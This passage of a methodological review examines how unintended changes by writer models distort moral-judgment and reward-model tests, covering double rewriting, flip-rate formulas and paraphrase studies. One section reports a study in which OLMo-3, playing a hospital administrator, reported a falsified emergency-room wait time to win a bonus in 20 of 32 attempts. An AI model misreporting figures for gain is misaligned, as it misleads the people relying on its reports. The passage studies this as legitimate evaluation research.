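The intended effect, T, is half the difference between the two shifts, and the general effect of the added text, D, is half their sum. If the shifts were +10 and −2 points, for example, T would be 6 points and D would be 4 points.

The calculation fails if the drift changes direction along with the target feature. A writer model might invent a benefit of the killing in one variant and a further harm in the other, such as a child who would lose a father. Both inventions would count towards T. Blandfort and colleagues' approach is therefore good at removing the effect of extra text, but it cannot replace comparing the facts in the two variants.

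### The same facts told about "you" and about Dana

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, October 2026) puts much stricter limits on the writer models. It tests whether models act against their own moral judgment when they have something to gain, so every scenario needs two versions. In the acting version, the model is the main character ("You are Dana") and chooses what to do. In the judging version, it reads about Dana and says which option is right.

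In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency-room wait there is 38 minutes. The hospital will receive a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can report 38 minutes, adjust some hours that were filled in by hand and report 29, or ask for an extension. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that reporting the honest figure was right. When it was given Dana's role, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

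The two versions have to contain the same people and facts in the same order, and their lengths may differ by at most 15%. Only the pronouns and the framing of the role should change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person retellings had no rules about order or length, and Gemini's version of the gaming-chair story lost the reason for the gift. Keeping the sentences in order makes an omission like that easier to spot, because a reviewer can compare the two versions line by line.

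A limit on length catches only large omissions. In a story of 60 words or more, the nine-word sentence about permission to use the flatmate's car could be dropped without breaking the 15% rule. Somebody has to read the versions to check whether the facts match. The only human labels in the main set come from Reblitz-Richardson, who read 24 scenarios blind and judged which option was right, but not whether the two versions matched.

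Even if the facts matched perfectly, the two versions would differ in other ways. The job at risk belongs to "you" in one and to Dana in the other. The models could also reason before judging, but had to act by giving a single letter. To measure the effect of such differences alone, Reblitz-Richardson had the writer models produce another copy of each scenario without the pressure. In Dana's case, harmless sentences replace those about the bonus, the jobs and a log file. The table gives the average probability that OLMo-3 assigned to the wrong option in 136 scenarios selected according to its own choices.

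| | Acting | Judging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without pressure | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Two thirds of the difference between acting and judging was present even when the model had nothing to gain. A researcher with only the first row would have attributed the whole difference to temptation. Reblitz-Richardson relies on the difference between the two differences, which is 0.054 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.086.

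This subtraction removes any difference between acting and judging that is the same with and without the pressure, including the change of pronoun and the way of answering. Saving three jobs is a moral consideration as well as a temptation, so the copy without pressure is a different moral case. The subtraction also cancels the effect of that consideration if it affects the model's judgment and its action equally. The judgments did change, from 0.16 to 0.26, which a simple comparison of Dana's actions with and without the bonus would not have shown.

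The subtraction cannot remove drift that appears in only one of the four texts. For example, if one acting version did not say that the hand-filled hours were unreliable because the writer model left this out, the effect of that omission would remain in the result. It would matter less in an average over many scenarios, provided that such errors did not all shift the result in the same direction.

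In a later test on 586 scenarios, with single-letter answers in both versions, pressure widened the gap in OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 but did not detectably widen it in three other models given the same scenarios. If faulty texts alone had caused the effect, it would probably have appeared in more of the models.

### When the writer model affects the result

Reblitz-Richardson also had Claude Opus 5 write half the scenarios and GPT-5.5 write the other half. A model from each provider labelled the scenarios written by the other provider's model. The labelling models chose the intended right option in 262 of 288 cases, and nearly all the disagreements were about a neutral option, such as asking for more time. This check also found three GPT-written variants in which the labels for the right and wrong options were reversed, and Reblitz-Richardson excluded them from the analysis.

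Using two models to write the scenarios revealed a difference between their sets that a single writer would have hidden. In scenarios about favouring one's own group, OLMo-3's majority choice went against its judgment in none of the 11 that Claude wrote, but in 38% of the 13 that GPT wrote. Counting only the majority choice exaggerates the contrast. Measured with probabilities, the gaps were 0.13 for Claude's scenarios and 0.22 for GPT's, with overlapping intervals. In a blind reading that included these scenarios, Reblitz-Richardson found the labels about equally reliable for both writers.

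GPT may have described the same pressure in words that tempted OLMo-3 more, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test this directly. A test in which each model paraphrased the other's scenarios, with 20 scenarios on each side, was inconclusive. OffTheRails and Contextual MoralChoice each used only one model to write scenarios, so neither could have detected such a difference between writer models.

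## Rewriting a text and then rewriting it back

One way to separate the effect of the target feature, T, from that of drift, D, is to have the writer model undo its own change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* for reward models, which score a language model's answers and help to train it. They posted the paper in October 2024 and published the final version at a machine learning conference in July 2025.

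They wanted to know, for example, whether a reward model scores long answers higher because they are long. Comparing the long and short answers in a dataset cannot show this, because the long ones may also be more helpful. So they had GPT-4o lengthen or shorten each answer and told it to change nothing else. GPT-4o still corrected typos, removed formatting codes and made casual answers tidier and slightly more formal. Any of these changes can affect the score.

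### Three texts instead of two

For a short answer, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o makes the original longer. This is the first rewrite.
2. GPT-4o makes the first rewrite shorter again. This is the restored version.
3. The reward model scores both, and the researchers subtract the restored version's score from the first rewrite's.

The researchers compare two texts that GPT-4o wrote, so both should have its tidy layout and correct spelling. The original's score doesn't affect the result.

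Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be the text that results when the writer model rewrites y to have the attribute (w = 1) or to lack it (w = 0). The estimated effect is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original lacks the attribute,

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has it.

Reber and colleagues average the results within each group of originals, then combine the two averages, weighting each by the size of its group. They credit the statistician Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting rewrites of rewrites, originally to check whether the first rewrites were perfect.

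### The assumptions behind the cancellation

The proof divides a text's features into the target attribute W, features Z that rewriting never touches, such as the language, and features ξ that it may alter, such as grammar. It then needs two assumptions. The first is that the score is a sum,

R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ),

so the alterable features add or subtract the same amount whatever the rest of the text is like. The second is that each rewrite draws a new ξ at random from the same distribution, regardless of the text it starts from and the direction of the change.

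B then has the same average in the first rewrite and in the restored version, so subtracting one score from the other leaves, on average, the effect of the attribute, A(1, Z) − A(0, Z). Using more texts makes the estimate more precise, but the drift in any single pair may not cancel.

### Tests on film reviews and answers

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. The table shows the scores for one review with typos in 30% of its words and one without typos.

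| Review | Original | First rewrite | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Restoring the first review raised its score by 2 points because GPT-4o had corrected the spelling along the way. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, as Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

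The advantage was smaller in a test of whether length affects a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Reber and colleagues used about 9,000 reviews and gradually made the positive ones longer than the negative ones. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate became slightly more negative as the imbalance grew.

A method that always returned zero would pass both tests. Reber and colleagues therefore ran a third test, on 5,148 answers, using an attribute that should matter, helpfulness. They varied how often the helpful answers were also complex. The double-rewrite estimate was the most stable, but nobody knows the true effect, so the test cannot show that the estimate was right.

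Some of their published scores show how much restoring can matter in ordinary texts. For eight randomly chosen answers from the length experiment, the restored version's score differed from the original's by an average of 0.019 in either direction, while the two rewrites differed by only 0.007. The longer text scored higher in all eight cases when compared with the original, but in only five when both texts were rewrites. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be largely an artefact of naive comparisons.

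### A moral example

Suppose a judge model rates, from 0 to 100, how much Dan is to blame for borrowing and scratching his flatmate's car. A writer model changes a neighbour in the scenario to a stranger, then changes the stranger back to a neighbour. Both rewrites keep the detail that the flatmate gave permission, but the first adds that Dan parked "carelessly", and the second keeps that word.

| Version | Injured person | "Carelessly" | Blame |
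|---|---|---|---|
| Original | neighbour | no | 20 |
| First rewrite | stranger | yes | 38 |
| Restored | neighbour | yes | 32 |

The two rewrites differ by 38 − 32 = 6 points, which is the effect of the stranger alone. The naive difference of 38 − 20 = 18 points looks like a strong bias against helping strangers, but the other 12 points come from the word "carelessly". The difference between the restored version and the original, 32 − 20 = 12 points, confirms this.

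This works because the drift survived the return journey. More generally, let K be the part of the drift D that survives, and let N be the effect of any new drift in the restored version. If all the effects simply add up, then

first rewrite − original = T + D,

first rewrite − restored = T + (D − K) − N.

The second result equals T only if D = K + N, at least on average. In the example, D and K are both 12 and N is 0. Correcting typos fits this pattern because one rewrite can fix them all and leave none for the next, but drift in moral cases often will not fit it.

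### Drift that disappears on the way back

If the second rewrite undoes some drift, K is zero and the drift counts as part of the target effect. In Sauter and Schirmer's hostage dilemma, for example, a model asked to remove the emphasis on consequences would probably also delete the benefit that GPT-4o had invented, preventing further crimes. The two rewrites would then differ in both the emphasis and the benefit, and the method would measure their combined effect.

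The direction of the change can matter in a similar way. In an experiment from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model rewrote advice in a different style, with instructions to keep the verdict and stance. Only 36.5% of the 15,705 rewrites kept the original persona. The model turned 34% of the advice from a gloomy "Doomer" and 38% of the advice from a "Stoic" into that of a "Healer". A writer model with this tendency might overdo a request to make a character kinder and only partly carry out a request to make them harsher. The drift would then differ between the two steps and not cancel out.

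### Lost facts and accumulating losses

If the first rewrite leaves out the sentence about the flatmate's car, the second cannot restore the permission, because the writer model is given only the rewritten story. One of Reber and colleagues' examples shows a similar loss. The original was a helpful summary of a conversation about treating anxiety, and GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." Asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o could only ask what the reader wanted to know about pills. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047, and the restored "helpful" version 0.040.

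Losses like this also accumulate, contrary to the assumption that both rewrites draw their unwanted changes from the same distribution. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of dropping the permission, and that its absence always adds 20 points of blame. The permission is missing from 10% of the first rewrites but from 19% of the restored versions, because the second rewrite drops it from a tenth of the stories that still had it. If the true effect of the stranger is 6 points, the averages are

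first rewrite − original = 6 + 0.10 × 20 = 8,

first rewrite − restored = 6 + 0.10 × 20 − 0.19 × 20 = 4.2.

The naive estimate is 2 points too high and the double-rewrite estimate is 1.8 points too low, so the extra rewrite hardly reduces the error. Starting with a stranger in half the originals would solve this if permissions were equally likely to disappear in both directions, because the double-rewrite estimate for that half would be 1.8 points too high and the two errors would cancel.

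The researcher could also have the writer model produce both texts directly from the original, one with a stranger and one that keeps the neighbour. Each text would then have one chance to lose the permission. However, a model with nothing to change may copy the story, in which case only the version with the stranger would contain drift.

There is some evidence that the effects of repeated rewriting accumulate. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of models and found that properties such as toxicity and positivity moved towards stable levels. If a text reaches such a level in one step, the first rewrite and the restored version will both be at that level. If it takes several steps, the restored version will be closer to that level than the first rewrite is, and this difference will distort the estimate.

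Stronger models should lose fewer facts. Laban and colleagues had 19 models make an edit and then reverse it, and scored how much of the original document came back on a scale from 0 to 100. After one round trip, GPT-4o scored 45.6, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8. The test used long work documents and complicated edits, so even GPT-4o would probably do much better on a story as short as Dan's.

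### Moral features that interact

Even when the permission is missing from both rewrites, and so appears to cancel, the result can be misleading. Readers may think that the flatmate would have agreed to help a neighbour she knows but not a stranger. The blame ratings might then be:

| | Neighbour | Stranger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With permission | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Without permission | 35 | 55 | 20 |

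If the first rewrite drops the permission, the comparison between the rewrites gives 55 − 35 = 20 points. This is the correct effect for a case without permission, but the researcher wanted the effect in the original case, which is 6 points. Interactions like this violate the assumption that the score is a simple sum. They are common in moral judgment, since consent, intention and roles often determine how much another feature matters.

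In Reber and colleagues' vowel test, the review without typos shows this kind of drift. It originally began "My girlfriend once brought around", and GPT-4o changed the girlfriend to "An ex-girlfriend" so that the review would start with a vowel. The restored version says "My ex-girlfriend". The scores barely moved because the relationship has little to do with the quality of a film review. If the same change occurred in a story about what people owe each other, both rewrites would describe a separated couple, and the estimate would apply to that couple rather than the original one.

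### Averages and single pairs

Opposite changes can cancel in an average, as with Greco and colleagues' vertical shifts, so a set of faulty pairs can still give an accurate estimate. A flip rate is especially vulnerable to faulty pairs because it counts changes in either direction, so opposite errors don't offset each other.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting in a way that raises a similar problem. They tested whether reward models and other judge models preferred answers that GPT-4o had made longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like. They counted how often each version won instead of averaging the differences in score, and the proof does not cover such counts. When two scores are close, a little leftover drift can change which version wins. But they also had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature,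 and the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. As in Sauter and Schirmer's study, that comparison is more reliable because people and models read the same texts.

The restored version can also help a researcher find faulty pairs. If it lacks a fact that the original contains, one of the two rewrites must have dropped it. But the restored version does not show which one, as Laban and colleagues point out about their own round trips. It also does not reveal an error that the second rewrite undoes, such as the invented benefit in the hostage dilemma.

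### Later work and moral cases

Later research on reward models has not adopted double rewriting as a standard method. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites the method but trains its reward model on originals paired with single rewrites, and acknowledges that other attributes may also change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to improve the rewrite by first locating the part of the answer that needs to change. *VoirDire* (2026) includes separate error terms for accidental changes to the content under evaluation and for other side effects, and notes that a rewrite can pass its checks and still contain such changes.

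Nobody appears to have published a test in which a model rewrites a moral case and then rewrites it back, and some of the edits in existing studies would be hard to reverse. For example, in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, Gemini removed a background sentence from a post, and a second request could not recover it from the shortened version. To handle such edits, Laban and colleagues had the model record the lost information in a separate file. For moral cases, a researcher could list the facts that must stay the same, including who gave permission for what, and supply the list with both requests.

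Sauter and Schirmer's relationship variants would be a good place to start with double rewriting, because "your family" can be changed back to "a group of hostages" and their measure is already an average difference in probabilities. Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

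## How drift is counted as model inconsistency

A flip rate is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ, whatever the reason. Researchers who read it as a measure of the judge model's inconsistency assume that nothing morally relevant drifted in any pair. If some pairs did drift, the flip rate is an average over pairs with drift and pairs without it.

### The flip rate as a mixture

Let d be the share of pairs that drifted, s the flip rate on sound pairs and r the flip rate on drifted pairs. The observed flip rate is

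F = (1 − d) × s + d × r,

which can be rearranged as

F − s = d × (r − s).

Drift therefore raises the flip rate only if drifted pairs flip more often than sound ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have drifted, and that a judge model flips on 5% of the sound pairs and 60% of the drifted ones. There are then 45 + 60 = 105 flips, a flip rate of 10.5%, and more than half of them come from the tenth of pairs that drifted. An audit of randomly chosen pairs can make drift look like a minor problem even when it accounts for most of the apparent inconsistency.

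The experiment measures only F. An audit can estimate d, and the noise floor gives a rough estimate of s if the judge's only inconsistency is random variation.

### Point-of-view rewrites

The formula can test whether drift alone could explain the 24.3% flip rate that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found after point-of-view rewrites. If it could, a faithful retelling would change verdicts no more often than a second reading of the original would, so s would equal the noise floor of 8.3%. At least one of the two reviewers saw an unintended change in 26% of the audited texts. With d = 0.26,

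r = (0.243 − 0.74 × 0.083) / 0.26 ≈ 0.70,

so about 70% of the drifted pairs would have to flip. The stricter estimate of 8%, from the reviewer who flagged fewer texts, would require a rate of 208%, which is impossible. Even if all of those pairs flipped, the total would reach only 15.6%. For drift to explain everything, at least 17% of the retellings must have drifted.

The table shows the overall flip rate that the formula predicts for different values of d and r.

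| Share of pairs drifted | r = 12% | r = 30% | r = 50% | r = 70% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| 26% | 9.3% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 24.3% | 32.1% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 19.2% | 29.2% | 39.2% | 54.2% |

A flip rate of 70% among drifted retellings seems too high. When Gemini was instructed to add an admission of guilt or a history of similar behaviour, only 10% to 12% of verdicts flipped. Schröder and colleagues chose 30 rewordings that altered the meaning, and people's average rating changed sides on only eight. If 26% of retellings drifted and 30% of those flipped the verdict, drift would explain about a third of the flips in excess of the noise floor.

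The calculation depends on several assumptions. The weakest is the value of d, because the audit gives no separate drift rate for point-of-view rewrites. If the reviewers' sample was spread evenly over the eleven kinds of rewrite, it contained about 18 point-of-view rewrites, and the 26 flagged texts could have included anywhere from none to all of them. Point-of-view rewrites probably drift more than average. If half of them drifted, a flip rate of 40% on those pairs would be enough.

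The published noise floor is also too high for this purpose. Using the more comparable floor of 3% to 5.5% raises the required rate from 70% to between 78% and 85%.

The formula also does not show that drift caused the flips on drifted pairs. Judges flip more often on finely balanced posts, and if those posts are also harder to retell accurately, drifted pairs will flip more often even where the drift made no difference. But finely balanced posts cannot explain every flip. On 59% of the posts, no surface edit changed a verdict, which suggests that the judges were fairly settled, yet almost two thirds of those posts still had a flip after a point-of-view rewrite.

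All four judges read the same retellings, so d was the same for each, yet GPT-4.1 flipped on 17.2% and Qwen on 30.2%. For drift in 26% of the texts to explain both figures, GPT-4.1 would have to flip on 55% of the drifted pairs and Qwen on 88%. The difference must come from the models, but it could be a difference in how strongly they react to the same drift.

The judges also agreed with each other about as often as before. Agreement between pairs of judges rose by 3.0 percentage points after first-person retellings and fell by 0.8 points after third-person ones. If each judge had changed about a quarter of its verdicts at random, agreement would have fallen sharply. Something must have pushed the judges in similar directions. Drift could do this, but so could the new point of view or the new answer labels.

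### Different answer labels

The retold posts also came with labels about fault instead of the forum's own labels. But the prompt for third-person retellings still used the forum's wording, with a question about whether the main person was "the asshole".

If the new labels alone flip some verdicts, s is higher than the noise floor and drift accounts for fewer of the flips. For example, if the labels made faithful retellings flip 15% of the time and d = 0.26, the drifted pairs would need to flip 51% of the time instead of 70% to produce the same overall flip rate.

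Nobody has measured the labels' effect separately. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's other changes to the instructions flipped about 22% of verdicts on unedited posts, but this is weak evidence that the labels could account for almost all of the 24.3%, because the two figures come from different mixtures of posts. The 22% is based on 100 posts, chosen so that each of four verdicts made up a quarter of GPT-4.1's judgments. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those are by far the most stable, so the same changes would probably flip fewer verdicts there.

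A simple control would be to have the models judge the original posts with the new labels. Skipping this step would be unwise, because GPT-4o's apparent principle about the trolley problem turned out to depend on the wording of the question.

### Faulty inputs among reported failures

The best evidence on how often faulty rewrites cause false alarms comes from outside ethics. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes in full the study that Terragni later summarised in a magazine column. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran 561,267 test groups, each with an original input and one or more altered versions. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying how two things are related. Simple programs made some alterations, such as typing errors, and the language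 model Hermes 2 made the more complex ones, such as paraphrases.

On average, 18% of the groups failed, meaning the outputs were not related as expected. Cho and colleagues divided 967 of these failures among themselves and read them. (The paper's introduction and the column give the number as 937.) They judged 62% to be real errors by the model under test.

The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. For example, Hermes 2 misspelt "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and the question no longer made sense. Other false alarms arose because the software that compared the answers did not recognise that two answers were equivalent.

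Cho and colleagues sampled equally from every combination of model, task and alteration, although some alterations caused far more failures than others. The 62% is therefore not the share of real errors among all the failures.

Moral tests with a fixed list of verdicts avoid most problems with comparing answers. The study's own task with three fixed answers, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had no false alarms caused by comparing answers. Faulty inputs are therefore likely to cause a larger share of the false alarms in moral tests with fixed verdicts.

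### Why repeating a test does not expose drift

Repeating a test will identify verdict differences that were random, but a difference that recurs may still come from a faulty input rather than a real inconsistency. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times without changing the texts. Among the failures they had read by hand, 21% of the real ones recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of those caused by a faulty input.

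A rerun produces new answers to the same two texts, so any difference between the texts remains. If a variant of Dan's story leaves out the flatmate's permission, that permission is missing in all ten runs. A judge model whose verdict depends on permission can then give one verdict on the original and another on the variant every time. Many real inconsistencies are less regular because they occur where the model could give either verdict.

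A researcher who kept only the failures that recurred ten times would keep a larger share of the faulty inputs than of the real errors. In these data, the ratio of faulty inputs to real errors would more than double.

Having the writer model produce several new variants from the original would be more informative. If the model dropped the permission by accident, most of the new variants should include it. But this would not reveal a systematic change, such as a softer tone caused by asking for neutral language.

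The percentages should not be applied to moral tests, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and some of the faulty inputs came from deliberate misspellings, which a study of moral consistency would be unlikely to use. Newer writer models probably also make fewer mistakes. However, rerunning a judge model cannot reveal drift in a moral test either, because the texts stay the same. If the judge model is very stable, nearly every flip caused by drift will recur.

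### SaGE and its paraphrase baseline

An early study of moral consistency shows how easily a test can overlook this problem. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) took 10,000 moral questions and used Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to write five paraphrases of each. Eleven models answered them. A language model then stated the "rule of thumb" behind each answer, such as that people should keep their promises.

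SaGE (Semantic Graph Entropy) uses the distances between embeddings of the answers or rules to measure how similar they are across paraphrases of one question. A higher score means greater consistency. The highest score for any model's answers was 0.681, and Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent.

That conclusion holds only if the paraphrases ask the same question. The researchers judged Vicuna's paraphrases suitable after looking at some of them. They kept only those above a threshold on an automatic score that rewards similar meaning and different wording. Human raters compared only the answers, so we don't know how often a paraphrase changed the question.

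Vicuna's instructions were to preserve the meaning but also to be concise, which may have encouraged such changes. A short moral question can lose a crucial condition when shortened further. For example, "Is it wrong to read my son's messages if I think he is in danger?" might become "Is it wrong to read my son's messages?" A model that answered no to the first and yes to the second would be consistent.

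An earlier version of the research, *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), includes a baseline that seems to address this. It applies the same kind of score to the paraphrased questions themselves, which scored 0.860, while the answers of five models scored between 0.457 and 0.681. The paper infers that the models are inconsistent, because their answers vary more than the questions do. (The two papers report GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answer scores the other way round, so at least one of them must have mixed the models up.)

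The baseline does not rule out drift, because it is an average over thousands of questions and a missing condition may hardly affect an embedding score. The researchers had also removed paraphrases with low scores for similarity and wording, so the rest were bound to look fairly similar.

The gap between 0.860 and 0.681 also does not prove that the models were inconsistent. Answers to a moral question can raise different points without contradicting each other, so they may score lower than paraphrased questions even when the question does not change. The appropriate baseline is a set of answers to one unchanged question.

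Bonagiri and colleagues made that comparison for 500 questions. They asked a model the same question five times, then asked it five paraphrases, and repeated this at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. Answers to the identical question became less consistent as the temperature rose, while consistency across paraphrases hardly changed. They took this as evidence that inconsistency is an intrinsic property of the models. But drift would have the same effect, because paraphrases that ask different questions call for different answers at any temperature. The experiment shows that randomness is not the only cause of the variation, but finding out whether the rest is inconsistency in the models would require comparing the questions.

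### Tests with stricter checks

More recent work has tried to limit drift and still found inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) name "meaning drift" as a rival explanation for earlier results. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase factual and mathematical questions, then used two automatic checks to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. People checked about 1,250 pairs, and agreement that the questions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. They also removed random sampling from the models' answers as far as possible.

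Across 13 models, in up to 23% of cases, the result for the original question differed from the most common result across its paraphrases. An isolated faulty paraphrase would seldom change the most common result, so this is good evidence of real inconsistency, at least for factual and mathematical questions.

Another of their measures is more vulnerable to drift because a single faulty paraphrase is enough to make a set count as inconsistent. In up to 47% of the sets, at least two versions of a question received different results. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of drifting, about 23% of sets of five would contain at least one that drifted.

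The results for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, suggest that some drift remained. Every model did worse when the problems were paraphrased, by about 5 percentage points on average. When Faghih and colleagues counted only the most common result for each problem, the average loss was about 1 point. Drift in roughly one paraphrase in twenty would produce this pattern, but models that are less reliable with unfamiliar wording could produce a similar one.

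Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured failure rates before and after checking the variants. In one test, a program deleted the word that most influenced a small classifier's rating of a film review. The rating changed in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after automatic checks of meaning and fluency.

Across the whole study, people thought that 74% of such deletions left the correct label unchanged, but that only 44% read naturally. The meaning check was also too strict, since people judged that 66 of the 108 variants it rejected in the human evaluation had kept the correct label. It would therefore be wrong to attribute nine tenths of the failures to changed meanings. An unfiltered failure rate can include many false inconsistencies, but a strict filter can also remove real ones.

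Two studies of moral judgment report few flips after paraphrasing. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer model families gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a model that gives the same verdict on all ten pairs could still have a true flip rate of 26%.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 medical dilemmas that physicians had reviewed. Paraphrasing flipped fewer than 9% of the models' decisions, which was not clearly different from the 3% that flipped when the models saw the same text again. A low flip rate limits how many flips drift can have caused. By the formula, even if a fifth of these paraphrases had drifted, at most a third of the decisions on those could have flipped.

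Paraphrasing a moral case therefore doesn't have to change many verdicts. The much higher rate for point-of-view rewrites more likely comes from something specific to them, such as the new narrator, the new labels or an unusual amount of drift.

### Hidden inconsistency

Drift can also make a judge model look more consistent than it is. In the formula, this happens when r is smaller than s. Suppose that a judge model is biased against strangers and flips on 30% of sound pairs when a neighbour becomes a stranger, but on only 5% of pairs in which the writer model has also made the injury more serious. If a fifth of the pairs have drifted in this way, the overall rate is

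0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

The drift has hidden 5 percentage points of real inconsistency. If every pair had drifted this way, the flip rate would be 5% and the model would appear almost unbiased.

A model that fails to detect drift also scores well, as GPT-4o-mini would have with the "shame" and "shave" versions of the beard sentence.

The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Pair | Same verdict | Different verdict |
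|---|---|---|
| Sound | consistency | real inconsistency |
| Drift too slight to justify a new verdict | consistency | overreaction |
| Drift that justifies a new verdict | missed difference or hidden bias | false inconsistency |

A flip rate counts everything in the right-hand column as inconsistency and everything in the middle column as consistency. Subtracting an estimate of false inconsistency from the flip rate would correct only the first of these mistakes.

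### One-sided drift

Drift that mostly goes in one direction does not average out, so it can make the judge model appear to have a bias that it does not have.

Suppose a judge model treats neighbours and strangers alike, but the writer model omits the flatmate's permission from 10% of the stranger variants. If half of those omissions turn a favourable verdict into blame, people who help strangers will be blamed 5 percentage points more often than people who help neighbours. Testing more stories would not remove this difference, but it would narrow the confidence interval and make the false bias look more certain.

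The point-of-view rewrites may contain a bias of this kind. Among the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,852 went against the narrator and 1,254 went in the narrator's favour. This could be because models are harsher on people who do not tell their own story, or because the rewrites hurt the narrator's case. Narrators usually explain their own reasons and describe the other person unfavourably, and a rewrite in neutral language may weaken both. The gaming-chair story, for example, lost the narrator's explanation of why they had needed the chair.

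Most original verdicts cleared the narrator, so even random flips would more often go from innocence to blame than the other way. Before attributing this imbalance to the models, a researcher would have to correct for the uneven starting verdicts and check whether the retellings dropped more points in the narrator's favour than points against the narrator.

### When a flip after drift is still a mistake

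Some flips on drifted pairs are real inconsistencies. People describe the same quarrel in different moods and with different skill, and a good judge should see past small differences in tone. If a judge model clears Dan when he "scratches" the car but blames him when he "dents" it, the model has overreacted, even though the change in wording was unintended. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly worry that people might receive different advice because of how well they present their story.

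Many of the changes in their audit may have been of this kind, since the reviewers thought that every text preserved the core conflict. Let j be the share of drifted pairs in which the change would justify a different verdict. False inconsistencies can then affect at most d × j of all pairs. If 26% of the retellings drifted (d = 0.26) and a quarter of those changes would justify a different verdict (j = 0.25), the limit would be 6.5%. The flip rate exceeded the noise floor by 16 percentage points, so at least 9.5 points would need another explanation, such as the labels or a real inconsistency.

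Nobody has measured j for these retellings. Researchers could estimate it by showing the original to one group of people and the variant to another, so that nobody could compare the two, and checking whether the groups' verdicts differed.

Borderline cases complicate this, because even a slight change in tone can reasonably change the verdict. A rating of blame from 0 to 100 would show how far the judgment moved. Suppose people's average rating rises from 48 to 52 when Dan "dents" the car instead of scratching it. If a judge model's rating also rises by 4 points, the change is not excessive, even if the model's yes-or-no verdict flips. If the rating rises by 30 points, most of that shift is the model's own error.
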